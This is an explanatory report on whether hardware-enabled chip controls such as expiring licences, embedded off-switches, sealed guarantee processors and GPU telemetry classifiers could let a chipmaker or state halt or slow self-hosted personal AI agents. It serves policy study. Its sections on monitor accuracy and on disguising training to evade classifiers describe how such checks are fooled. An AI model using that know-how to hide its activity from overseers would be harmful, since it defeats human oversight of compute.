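# Chip-level controls and self-hosted personal AI agents: could a chipmaker or a state keep an override?

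## What an override of a personal AI agent would require

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in or beside a computer chip that report on or restrict the chip's use. Researchers and legislators have proposed them as a way to govern artificial intelligence. A chip could prove roughly where it is, count the calculations it performs, or stop working when a permission runs out. Most of the proposals are meant for large data centres, where companies train and run their biggest models. But people also run AI on their own computers, including personal AI agents, which are AI systems that act for one person over time and use that person's accounts, files and tools.

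An override is the power to stop, slow or redirect an agent against its owner's will. It might halt an agent that was doing damage, but it might also let a stranger switch off an agent that someone depends on. As of December 2026, data-centre operators use chip tracking, but there is no public evidence of a permission lock on consumer AI hardware. Whether chip-level controls could give a chipmaker or a state an override therefore has to be judged largely from designs and from precedents in other devices.

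### The parts of a self-hosted agent

An agent is self-hosted when it runs on a machine that its user owns and controls, rather than on a company's servers. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Gore (2026), in *Run OpenClaw For Free On NVIDIA RTX GPUs & DGX Spark*, called it the fastest-growing project on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code.

Such an agent is built around a large language model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run that file. The agent also needs a memory, which OpenClaw keeps as plain text files on the owner's disk, with a small database for searching them. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a person can read these files without special software. The agent uses tools, which OpenClaw's developers call skills, to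 send an email, drive a web browser, change a calendar or open a file. An ordinary program connects these parts by calling the model repeatedly in a loop. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw as this kind of layer around a language model, written mostly in TypeScript, a common language for web software.

Only the model needs an AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, usually a graphics processor (GPU). The loop, the tools and the memory run on the machine's ordinary processor and disk. If someone disabled the chip, the agent's memory, passwords and instructions would survive, and the owner could connect them to a different model. OpenClaw users can do this in the settings, and Gore notes that they can switch models by typing a short command into the chat window.

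That setting may also point to a model in a company's cloud. An owner who chooses this has already accepted a kind of override, because the company can close the account. An override is harder to keep when the owner runs the model at home.

NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI chips, markets its DGX Spark as "Your Desktop Agent Computer". It is a small box with a 20-core processor and a GPU that share either 64 or 128 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA says it can run models with up to 200 billion parameters. This limit comes from the memory, since 200 billion parameters at four bits (half a byte) each take up 100 gigabytes.

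A gaming computer can also run OpenClaw with a local model. NVIDIA's installation guide, updated on 22 October 2026, covers both the DGX Spark and GeForce RTX graphics cards. Gore recommends an open-weight model of 35 billion parameters (Qwen 3.6) for the DGX Spark, one of 27 billion for cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and one of 4 billion for cards with 6 to 8 gigabytes. Core Electronics' *How to set up OpenClaw on the NVIDIA DGX Spark*, a retailer's guide updated in August 2026, has the agent run two scheduled jobs, a morning news brief and a watch on fuel prices. NVIDIA rates the risk of the installation as medium to high, even though these jobs sound harmless, because the agent can reach whatever files, accounts and commands its owner opens to it. The company advises owners to run the agent on a separate machine with its own accounts.

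### One request, from the owner to the chip and back

Suppose the owner uses a phone to ask the agent to find an hour on Thursday for a call with the accountant and to draft a reply to her email. The message travels through a chat service such as Telegram to OpenClaw's gateway, the program that runs all day on the home machine. *Agent loop*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, describes what happens next. The gateway finds the conversation the message belongs to and holds the message until any earlier turn in that conversation has finished. It then assembles the text the model will receive: standing instructions, descriptions of the available skills, background files, and the conversation so far. The model has no access to anything the gateway leaves out of this text, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains.

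The package goes to a model server, which in a fully local installation is another program on the same machine. The server splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The GPU then multiplies lists of numbers that represent the tokens by the model's weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The server picks one and adds it to the text, and the GPU repeats the calculation for the next. The GPU has to read all the weights the model uses for each new token, so memory speed limits how fast the model can generate text. NVIDIA gives the DGX Spark's memory speed as 273 gigabytes a second. If a model uses 27 billion parameters for every token, at half a byte each, the GPU has to read about 13.5 gigabytes per token, which allows roughly twenty tokens a second at best.

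The finished output is either a reply or a tool call, which is structured text that names a skill and its inputs, here perhaps the calendar and Thursday's date. If it is a tool call, OpenClaw checks the inputs against the skill's specification, runs the skill on the ordinary processor rather than the GPU, appends the result and sends the longer text back to the GPU. According to *ClawMobile* (2026), a paper on agents for smartphones, this loop ends when the model produces text with no tool call. The accountant's call might take four rounds, one to fetch her email, one to look at the calendar, one to save the draft and one to tell the owner. The gateway then stores the transcript and sends the answer to the phone.

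Anyone who can switch off the chip can break this chain at any round. Halting an agent means stopping or slowing it by denying it computation. Steering it means changing what it does while it keeps running, which is awkward to do from the chip. The accountant's address passes through the GPU only as numbers among billions of others. The program determines whether a tool call is carried out, and OpenClaw lets the owner install a check there that blocks a call before it runs. Steering is therefore more convenient through software that the owner controls.

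### Firmware, signatures and attestation

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. Whoever controls the firmware controls much of what the chip does, so makers protect it with digital signatures. A signature scheme uses a matching pair of very large numbers, called the private key and the public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message changes. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

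A chipmaker can put a public key into the chip at the factory and design the chip to load only firmware that carries a valid signature. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chip works in a similar way. NVIDIA fuses keys into the GPU during manufacture, and the chip verifies signed firmware each time it starts.

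Attestation uses signatures in the opposite direction. The device holds its own private key and signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, which others can check against a public key in a registry. The H100 can do this too. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, stress that the private key must exist only inside the chip's secure module, since anyone with a copy could forge the chip's statements. They also warn that even a trustworthy module can validly sign a false measurement if it is given one.

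A chip licence would use the same check to control whether a chip may run at full speed. The licence is a signed message that expires, and a locked chip stops or slows down without a valid one. It is unrelated to an export licence, which is a government's permission for goods to leave the country. The key holder is whoever can sign chip licences.

These techniques mostly protect a device's owner from other people, such as a thief or a hacker with modified firmware. Cloud companies use them to assure customers that nobody at the data centre can see their work. An override would use them against the owner, who has the machine at home and can open it without hurry. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers did not design the physical security of today's secure modules for an untrusted operator whom nobody inspects.

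### Why chips became a target for governance

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and so is a finished model once its weights are released or leaked, but each chip has to be made in a factory and can only be in one place at a time. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) built the standard argument on this difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in data centers that use a lot of power. Compute is excludable because a government can keep chips from a buyer far more easily than it can stop someone from downloading a file. It is quantifiable because chips and their operations per second can be counted. The supply chain is also extremely concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making most of the advanced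 AI chips on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

More recent figures support the last point. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking of all kinds reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Chips designed by NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of that compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A regulator with access to a dozen companies would therefore see most of the industry.

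Concentrated production also applies to a computer on a desk, since NVIDIA makes the DGX Spark and the GeForce cards, and a company can change a chip at the factory without entering anyone's home. The argument about detection does not carry over to such a computer. Sastry and colleagues concede that a single copy of a model needs so little compute that finding the computer it runs on is extremely hard, and that governing compute works less well for small deployments, especially when the weights are freely available. Their case mainly concerns training frontier models. They use "AI chips" to mean only data-centre chips, and the first safeguard they recommend is to exclude small-scale computing entirely. O'Gara and colleagues likewise suggest exempting gaming GPUs.

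The researchers who argue for chip controls are, for the most part, not asking for a lock on personal agents, but the same literature describes two ways the scope could widen. O'Gara and colleagues warn that dangerous models may in time become trainable on cheaper hardware, which would expand the set of chips that seem to need monitoring. They also describe a commercial motive. Some customers have bought gaming cards in bulk for AI training, in breach of NVIDIA's terms, and a chipmaker might welcome a way to restrict each product to its intended use. Exempting home machines is a policy choice that a later government or company could reverse.

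### Five conditions for a lasting override

For a control in a chip to give someone a lasting override over an agent at home, five things have to be true together.

1. The lock is in the chip that the person uses. A lock on data-centre chips leaves a DGX Spark under somebody's desk alone. Engineering designs bear on whether a lock is buildable, while the systems and laws now in use show whether anyone is moving towards one. Sales and replacement figures bear on how long it would take to arrive. For on-chip metering, one of the building blocks, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development at leading chip firms and then 4 more years for sufficiently wide deployment, so somewhere between five and a half and eight years from the decision to start.

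2. Someone other than the owner holds the key. If owners could sign their own chip licences, the lock would be a safety catch, perhaps a useful one, and nobody else would gain any power from it. The key holder could be the chipmaker, a state, or several parties who must all agree. Engineering designs show which of these arrangements are possible, and the political argument is about which of them anyone should accept.

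3. The owner cannot remove the lock. Removing a maker's restrictions from one's own device is known as a jailbreak, and the evidence on it comes from laboratory attacks on chip security and from the long history of locked consoles, phones and graphics cards. What counts is how well a break spreads. An attack that needs an electron microscope and a month of skilled work may free one chip. If the result is a file that anyone can download, it may free every chip of that model.

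4. No unlocked substitute is good enough. The owner might turn to an older card, a chip from another country, a rented server abroad or simply the computer's ordinary processor. "Good enough" depends on the errand, and the 4-billion-parameter model that Gore recommends for small graphics cards suggests that the bar for some errands is low. Technical analysis can say what weaker hardware manages, and supply data how much of it is around.

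5. The key holder is able and willing to use the key against individuals. Ability includes knowing which chip belongs to whom; a key holder without that knowledge can only switch off whole classes of machine and everyone who relies on them. The record of government internet shutdowns is evidence about willingness, and so is the way banks and other services treat modified phones. Incident reports bear on whether an emergency would give the key holder a good reason, and in time to matter.

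These conditions affect one another. A state that banned the sale of unlocked chips would put the lock into more homes and also reduce the supply of substitutes, while a published jailbreak would turn every locked chip of that model into a substitute. An override can be worth having even if some owners escape it. If a few thousand skilled owners broke the lock and all the others left it alone, the key holder would keep power over nearly every personal agent in the country. But the owners who escaped would include those most determined to do harm with an agent, so a lock that some owners can break is less useful for safety than for control.

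## Engineering designs: chips that need outside permission to run

Several researchers have published designs for a chip that needs outside permission to run. The designs are detailed enough to show how a person would live with a locked machine and who would have power over it. None of them is a product, and the researchers had data-centre chips in mind, so working out how the designs would function in a home takes some inference.

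Most of the designs combine three parts, which O'Gara and colleagues call licences, meters and throttling actions. The licence sets how much work the chip may do, the meter records how much it has done, and the throttle stops or slows the chip once the licence runs out. These parts can sit in the chip's firmware, in thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip, or in a second processor sealed in a box with it. Where they sit affects how hard the lock is to remove, how often the owner has to ask for permission, and how quickly the key holder can withdraw that permission.

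### Expiring licences checked by firmware

The quickest way to make a chip require outside permission is to change the firmware of an existing chip. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) sets out a minimal version of this idea, which its proponents call offline licensing. The licence is a small file containing one chip's identity number, the licence's own serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file with a private key. Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles, which would last 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days of continuous use, on a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second.

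Once the chip has started and verified its firmware, the firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that the identity number matches the chip, that the serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible number. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware. If the licence passes every check, the firmware permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip then works normally while the meter counts down. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence. If there is none, the chip returns an error and will not compute.

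This procedure doesn't need an internet connection. An owner can read out the chip's number, email it to the regulator and copy the licence back by hand. The owner can also store several licences in advance, which would give someone who depends on an agent some independence from the regulator. Petrie treats such a stockpile as a weakness, because the owner could keep computing after the regulator had stopped issuing licences. He suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they grant new ones.

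Under this design, the regulator signs the licences, but the chipmaker signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. The chipmaker could therefore release new firmware that accepts licences signed with a different key, or firmware with no lock at all. Petrie prefers that the regulator decide who gets a licence, since a company might be reluctant to refuse its customers. The chipmaker would still control the firmware, so a state that wanted sole control would also have to control what the company signs.

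Restarts are a problem for home machines because the chip loses whatever remains of its current licence when the power goes off. This matters little in a data centre, where chips run more or less continuously, but many people switch off their computers every night. The record of used licences also needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, microscopic links that a chip can burn once and never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. If each licence burns one, a chip with 300 spare eFuses and one restart a day would run out in about ten months. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request authorisation from the regulator at every start. Each request includes random data so that the owner cannot replay an old answer. The chip then needs no record of old licences, but its owner has to reach the regulator after every restart.

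A firmware lock could be installed on chips that people already own. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. Petrie also suggested that the lock would probably be simpler to program than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because a licence lock does not have to distinguish between kinds of work. NVIDIA's H100 appears to have the security features that the design needs.

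Getting owners to install the update is harder. Petrie proposes that governments require it, or that the warranty or easy export approval for future purchases depend on it. The prospect of easy export approval would strongly influence a company that buys thousands of chips a year, but hardly influence someone with one graphics card, who could keep the old firmware. Anyone who did install the update could not return to the old firmware, because the chip keeps a permanent minimum version number and rejects earlier versions.

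A throttle can slow a chip without stopping it completely. In a scheme from the American research organisation RAND, which Ansari summarises, a GPU with an expired licence runs at 1 percent of its normal computing performance, so a one-minute calculation would take an hour and forty minutes. The machine could still respond, and perhaps still show its owner a form for requesting a new licence.

The most similar product on the market is Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock extra functions in their processors. It is evidence that a large chipmaker can run a licensing system inside its processors and find buyers for it. But an Intel customer who declines the extras still has a working processor, whereas the RAND scheme would take away nearly all the performance the customer had already bought.

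### Off-switches spread through the chip

Firmware checks for permission in one place, so an attacker who bypasses that check can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of copies of the check into the silicon instead. Each copy is a small circuit, called a security block, that controls a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. Because a fault in any part of the chip spoils the overall calculation, an attacker who wanted to run the chip without permission would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

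Each block works independently, in this order:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, and it refuses to perform its operation.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. It is 128 bits (16 bytes) long.
3. Other circuits on the chip collect the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner's computer passes them to the key holder.
4. The key holder signs a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
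5. The block checks its licence against a public key that the maker has wired into the circuit. If the signature fits, the allowance rises by a set amount.
6. The allowance falls by one each time the block performs its operation. At zero the block stops.

Each licence is valid only for the nonce it was issued for, so old licences are useless. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, every block receiving two licences a day for five years, and estimates the chance that a new nonce matches an old one at about 1 in 10^25. (The paper's multiplication gives a result ten times too high, so the real chance is even smaller.) The nonce also prevents stockpiling licences, which the firmware design allows, because nobody can sign for a number the chip has not yet generated.

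The blocks take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors at four per gate. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 percent of the chip. Ansari considers the budget for each block tight, because smartcards and payment terminals have needed much extra circuitry to withstand attack. If that made every block five times larger, they would still take up only 2.5 percent of the chip. The bigger obstacle is that the chipmaker has to design the blocks into a new product, which Petrie acknowledges takes years.

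A firmware update can change who controls a firmware lock, but the public key in these blocks is wired into the circuit and can't be changed. Another company or government can therefore gain control of the chip only by obtaining the private key. If every copy of the private key were lost, every chip that depended on it would stop working permanently. Petrie lists deletion of the keys among the threats to the scheme and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

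### One home machine over a day

Petrie's paper has no example from a home, but its numbers are enough to construct one. Suppose a home computer has 1,000 blocks in its GPU and runs an agent like the one that arranged the call with the accountant. If each licence allows twelve hours of work at full speed, a chip in constant use needs two licences per block per day.

The owner switches the machine on at seven in the morning. The ordinary processor starts, and so do the agent's gateway and memory, but all 1,000 blocks are at zero, so the GPU cannot run the model. The chip outputs 1,000 nonces, or 16 kilobytes (Petrie's rough figure is 10 kilobytes), which the computer sends to the key holder. The key holder signs 1,000 licences. If each signature takes 64 bytes, a common size, 64 kilobytes come back. The exchange involves less data than one photograph, and the owner might not notice it. The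 agent then writes its morning news brief.

At noon the computer restarts to install an update. The restart resets every block to zero and erases the rest of the morning's allowance, so the machine has to repeat the exchange.

In the evening a storm cuts off the household's internet connection. The agent keeps working on local files because the GPU still has the allowance it received at noon. Then the power fails for a second, the machine restarts, and the GPU will not run until the key holder answers. The owner could send the 16 kilobytes through a phone, if it has a signal. For data centres in this position, Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying the nonces out on a storage device.

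On the same machine, the key holder can stop an agent only by refusing the next licence and waiting for the current allowance to run out. Petrie calls the design a deadman's switch, since nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that may be shielded or disconnected. A GPU that has just received its allowance can do another twelve hours of work. Because the meter counts operations, an agent that uses the GPU for two hours a day could continue for six days, though a restart would stop it at once. The key holder could shorten the wait by granting smaller allowances, but network faults would then stop more machines whose owners had done nothing wrong. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs.

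The key holder would find it hard to refuse one particular person, because the nonces are random numbers and, in the main version of the design, a chip holds no secret that could prove its identity. A refused owner could pass the chip's nonces to a friend, who could submit them as if they came from the friend's own machine. The extra requests would look like extra restarts. To prevent this, the key holder would have to link requests to particular chips.

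Petrie describes other kinds of block that would make the connection, because each block has its own identity number or secret key. Some would suit a home even less. One kind burns a one-time memory element for each licence. Petrie allows for 2,000 of these elements, enough for one licence a day over five years, but a machine that restarted four times a day would use them up in about sixteen months.

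Another kind needs no cryptography. The block and the key holder share a list of 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 of them. The list is good for about 100 licences, which Petrie spreads over five years, assuming the chips rarely restart. If the owner switched the machine off every night, each restart would use up a licence, and the list would run out in little more than three months.

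Everyone with a locked machine would also depend on the key holder every day. A billion computers with two exchanges a day would need two billion signatures daily, about 23,000 a second. If the signing service failed one morning, every agent whose owner had switched it off the night before would stay down until somebody repaired the service.

### A second processor in a sealed box

*flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flex HEGs), which would be more adaptable than a yes-or-no licence. It required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently destroying the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The fullest account of the design is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned.

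In this design, the AI chip and its memory sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a small general-purpose computer called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt, sign or block them. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, describes an earlier version that also has an interlock, so that the AI chip executes only the instructions that the guarantee processor has marked as permitted.

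Fine conducting tracks run through the walls of the enclosure. Cutting or drilling into a wall changes their electrical properties, and sensors respond by wiping the private keys from both chips. The makers can also have the sensors blow a large number of microscopic fuses, which permanently ruins the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which means the key holder could stop a chip but not destroy it. A battery powers the sensors when the machine has no power, and in the interim report, losing the battery also triggers the response. A data centre can replace its batteries on schedule, but a home computer left in a cupboard for a few years might no longer work when its owner took it out.

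Companies such as IBM already sell cryptographic processors in enclosures of this kind, but GPUs give off far more heat. According to the interim report's calculation, a 700-watt chip in a box with a copper wall two centimetres thick would be 42 degrees hotter than the outside of the box.

The guarantee processor gets its rules from its firmware. The designers suggest that it should block the AI chip unless the firmware is updated about every three months. Whoever signs the updates can therefore change the rules, or stop the chip by withholding a signature. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that should be. Their options range from the chip's owner alone to a group of states acting together. The rules could apply to the size of a computation, the location of the chip or the model it runs, so the signer could forbid particular uses while allowing others.

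The same authors saw that forced updates could be used to tighten the rules without limit. Their interim report proposes that every chip could always return to a permanently approved version of the firmware with one basic rule, such as a maximum number of chips that may work together. A single GPU in a home would always satisfy that rule. A guarantee processor with this fallback would give nobody an override of a self-hosted agent, whereas without it the signers would have a powerful one. The two designs might look the same from outside. The report also calls for an open-source design that can run without any network connection, and it rules out contact with a regulator unless the owner has reviewed and allowed it.

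The design is hard to build, but several partial versions exist. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare new hardware inside the chip or on its circuit board, parts that technicians add to existing machines, new firmware, and ordinary software. New hardware is the most secure option but would take the longest to become available. A promising shortcut is to replace the network controller that a data-centre chip uses to exchange data with other chips. Gaming cards have no network controller of their own, so this would not work on most home machines. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that data-centre operators would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent ordinarily and 5 percent if regulations required it.

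The interim report also mentions a prototype in progress, made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

### What the meter counts and where the chip is

Whom a licence restricts depends on what the chip meters. O'Gara and colleagues list several things a chip could count, including arithmetic operations, energy, and the data moved between the chip and its memory or between chips. A limit on traffic between chips would hinder someone training a large model on a cluster, but not the owner of a single GPU. A limit on memory traffic would directly affect a home agent. The 27-billion-parameter model moves 13.5 gigabytes per token, so it would use up an allowance of one petabyte (a million gigabytes) after about 74,000 tokens. The throttle can be just as selective, for instance by slowing memory transfers while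 leaving arithmetic at full speed.

A meter can also report computation without limiting it. In the interim version of the guarantee processor, each chip attaches to its results a signed "receipt" recording how much computation went into them. Adding up the receipts gives the total for training a model, and a regulator could learn that the total was below some limit without learning the exact figure. The receipts do not let anyone stop a chip, but they could be a reason to refuse the next licence.

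The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, and Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to add metering. It would also be the weakest against a determined owner, because NVIDIA designed the counters for finding faults and the firmware can access them. Ansari thinks they could be useful where the companies being measured are willing to cooperate, but a person resisting an override would not be.

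Permission to run can also depend on a chip's location. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security and advanced AI, proposes firmware that automatically deactivates or limits a chip if it is moved to an unauthorised area. This is meant to make smuggled chips less useful, not to provide perfect security. Petrie and colleagues describe a stricter rule for the guarantee processor, under which a chip stops unless it can prove it is near a trusted landmark, such as a server at a known address.

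The first rule stops only chips that turn up in the wrong place, while the second also stops a home user's chip if a poor or missing connection keeps it from proving where it is. O'Gara and colleagues note that a slow reply leaves a chip's location uncertain, and that regulators could respond by assuming the worst about where it is. A location rule works without knowing who owns a chip, so a key holder could use it to switch off all the agents in a region, but it would be little help against one particular person in a permitted city.

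### How close the designs are to use

Ansari's April 2026 survey sorts its twenty mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates their readiness on a four-level scale. A mechanism is rated as currently deployable if a working prototype or production system exists, near-term if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, requiring R&D if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and speculative if there is no clear way to build it. Some mechanisms get more than one rating because they exist in easier and harder forms.

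Monitoring does best. Six of the seven monitoring mechanisms are deployable or near-term in at least one form, and only on-chip metering falls entirely under R&D. Enforcement has some deployable entries too, but those are export controls, the suspension of cloud accounts and legal reporting duties, none of which needs a lock in a chip. The controls in or beside the chip rate much lower:

| Control in or beside the chip | Function | Ansari's rating |
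|---|---|---|
| Location tracking by software | Monitoring | Near-term |
| Location tracking built into hardware | Monitoring | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Monitoring | Requires R&D |
| Renewable licences on today's commercial secure modules | Verification | Near-term |
| Renewable licences that resist a hostile state | Verification | Requires R&D |
| Claims checked by a guarantee processor | Verification | Requires R&D |
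| Embedded off-switches | Enforcement | Requires R&D |
| Licensing enforced by hardware | Enforcement | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Enforcement | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Limits on links between chips, built into the chip | Enforcement | Speculative |

The fourth row, renewable licences, is harder to classify. Ansari lists them under verification, but a chip in that scheme slows down or halts when its licence expires, so the scheme is also a lock in the ordinary sense. A basic version could be built on existing security hardware in the near term. This fits fairly well with Petrie's estimate of months for a firmware prototype, and suggests that a weak lock could be ready much sooner than a strong one. Most of the difference comes from making the lock resist physical attack.

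These ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published literature, and where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious assessment. Ansari did not test any chips, and a chipmaker's private work could be further along. But two years after Petrie thought a prototype would take three months, Ansari could still cite an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no functional prototypes.

The deployment plans also seem aimed at data centres. Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals, including compatibility with server racks and liquid cooling, and readiness by 2027 for the large data centres then under construction. None of the goals concerns a computer that is turned off at night or one that needs its GPU to run the display. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that states could verify AI work in data centres within a few years with a serious effort, but predicts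 severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons.

Chipmakers would also have a commercial reason to start with the large exported chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US Department of Commerce promise to exempt exported hardware with approved security and governance features from new restrictions. A company could then recover the cost of a lock by keeping foreign customers it might otherwise lose. To keep gaming cards out of data centres, a chipmaker would only need to limit how many can work together.

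## Technical analysis: what a chip can stop, slow or steer

A lock in a home computer's GPU could give the key holder four powers: observing, stopping, slowing and steering. Observing requires trustworthy measurements of what the machine is doing and a way to send them out. Stopping requires only a permission that can expire, and slowing also requires a throttle. Steering is harder because the key holder has to influence what the agent does with the computation it still gets.

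Most chip locks are designed only to halt computation. Petrie's off-switch paper leaves open who authorises a chip and on what grounds, and it requires that nobody be able to use the security blocks to manipulate computations or leak data. The circuits themselves can halt an agent but cannot steer it, although a key holder could still use the power to halt an agent to influence what it does.

### What measurements at the chip reveal

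Researchers have mostly used measurements of a GPU's activity to tell whether it is training a model or running a finished one (inference). During inference, the GPU passes text forward through the model's layers. During training, it also works backward through them to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference.

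This difference is fairly easy to detect. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using measurements such as power and network traffic. The result applies to computing clusters whose users were not hiding anything. Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to hide their activity.

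Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published a test of this kind in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They ran 162 workloads on nine NVIDIA GPU models, including a laptop RTX 4050 and a desktop RTX 5080, and read nine built-in counters once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. When they used knowledge of the classifier's inner workings to disguise training, the classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of the disguises it had not seen before.

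Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has the same counters, so many home machines already have them. But a determined owner could falsify the readings, as with the H100's counters. Rahman and Tajdari say a trustworthy monitor would need counters that the owner cannot alter, a signed channel for the readings, and attestation of the monitoring program.

A probe outside the chip avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models the classifier had not been trained on. The disguises they tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. However, they expect the method to require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring,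 which is hard to imagine in millions of homes.

Another approach is to ask operators to declare their work and check for anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's current during permitted work and used the recordings as a monitor's reference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. But adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of reference recordings made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. When Kimpson left the reading of prompts out of the reference, the monitor flagged all prompt reading as suspicious. A personal agent's work changes from day to day, so its owner would struggle to provide a complete reference.

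Other signals do not depend on trusted firmware or the maker's counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) uses delays and memory behaviour to show when a GPU is busy. These signals would help a regulator find undeclared activity, but would give little information about its purpose.

None of these methods can distinguish a harmful errand from a harmless one. If one agent drafts a polite email to an accountant and another uses the same model to draft an equally long email that tricks a pensioner into sending money, the GPUs do nearly identical work. Both tasks are inference, so a training detector would flag neither, but it would flag a hobbyist adapting a model to write better recipes.

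Even reading the text might not show whether a model is being misused. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the example of a model that searches for security flaws. The same request and answer could help a hired tester protect a company or a criminal break into it. The difference is who is asking and what they do next, much of which happens away from the computer.

Hardware can sometimes reveal content, however. Gargiulo and Kulp point to earlier attacks that reconstructed users' text from the activity of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could also read the data entering and leaving the AI chip. But judging errands this way would mean reading the owner's letters, bank statements and medical questions. Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that their counters reveal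 none of this.

False alarms would be a problem too. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the 30-second samples that contained no training. If that rate held at home, an agent that used the GPU for two hours a day would cause about seven false alarms daily. A key holder who stopped a chip at every alarm would mostly interrupt people who had done nothing wrong.

### An agent at 1 percent speed

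Stopping a GPU stops an agent's model from producing text, while slowing it lets the model continue at a lower speed. Under the RAND scheme, an expired licence cuts the GPU to 1 percent of its normal performance. If everything on the chip slows equally, an agent that normally writes 30 tokens a second would write 0.3, or one token every 3.3 seconds. The token counts below are illustrative.

| Errand | Tokens written | At full speed | At 1 percent |
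|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ask a tool to make one payment | 60 | 2 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Draft an email | 300 | 10 seconds | 16 minutes 40 seconds |
| Write a morning news brief | 900 | 30 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Reason at length about a hard problem | 20,000 | 11 minutes | 18.5 hours |

The agent also has to read before it can write. Suppose that, to arrange the call with the accountant, it reads 10,000 tokens of instructions and history and writes 500 tokens over its four rounds. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations per token, at two per parameter. A GPU that performs 100 trillion operations a second would read the text in about five seconds and write the output in 17. At 1 percent of that speed, reading takes nine minutes and writing takes 28, so the errand takes 37 minutes instead of 22 seconds.

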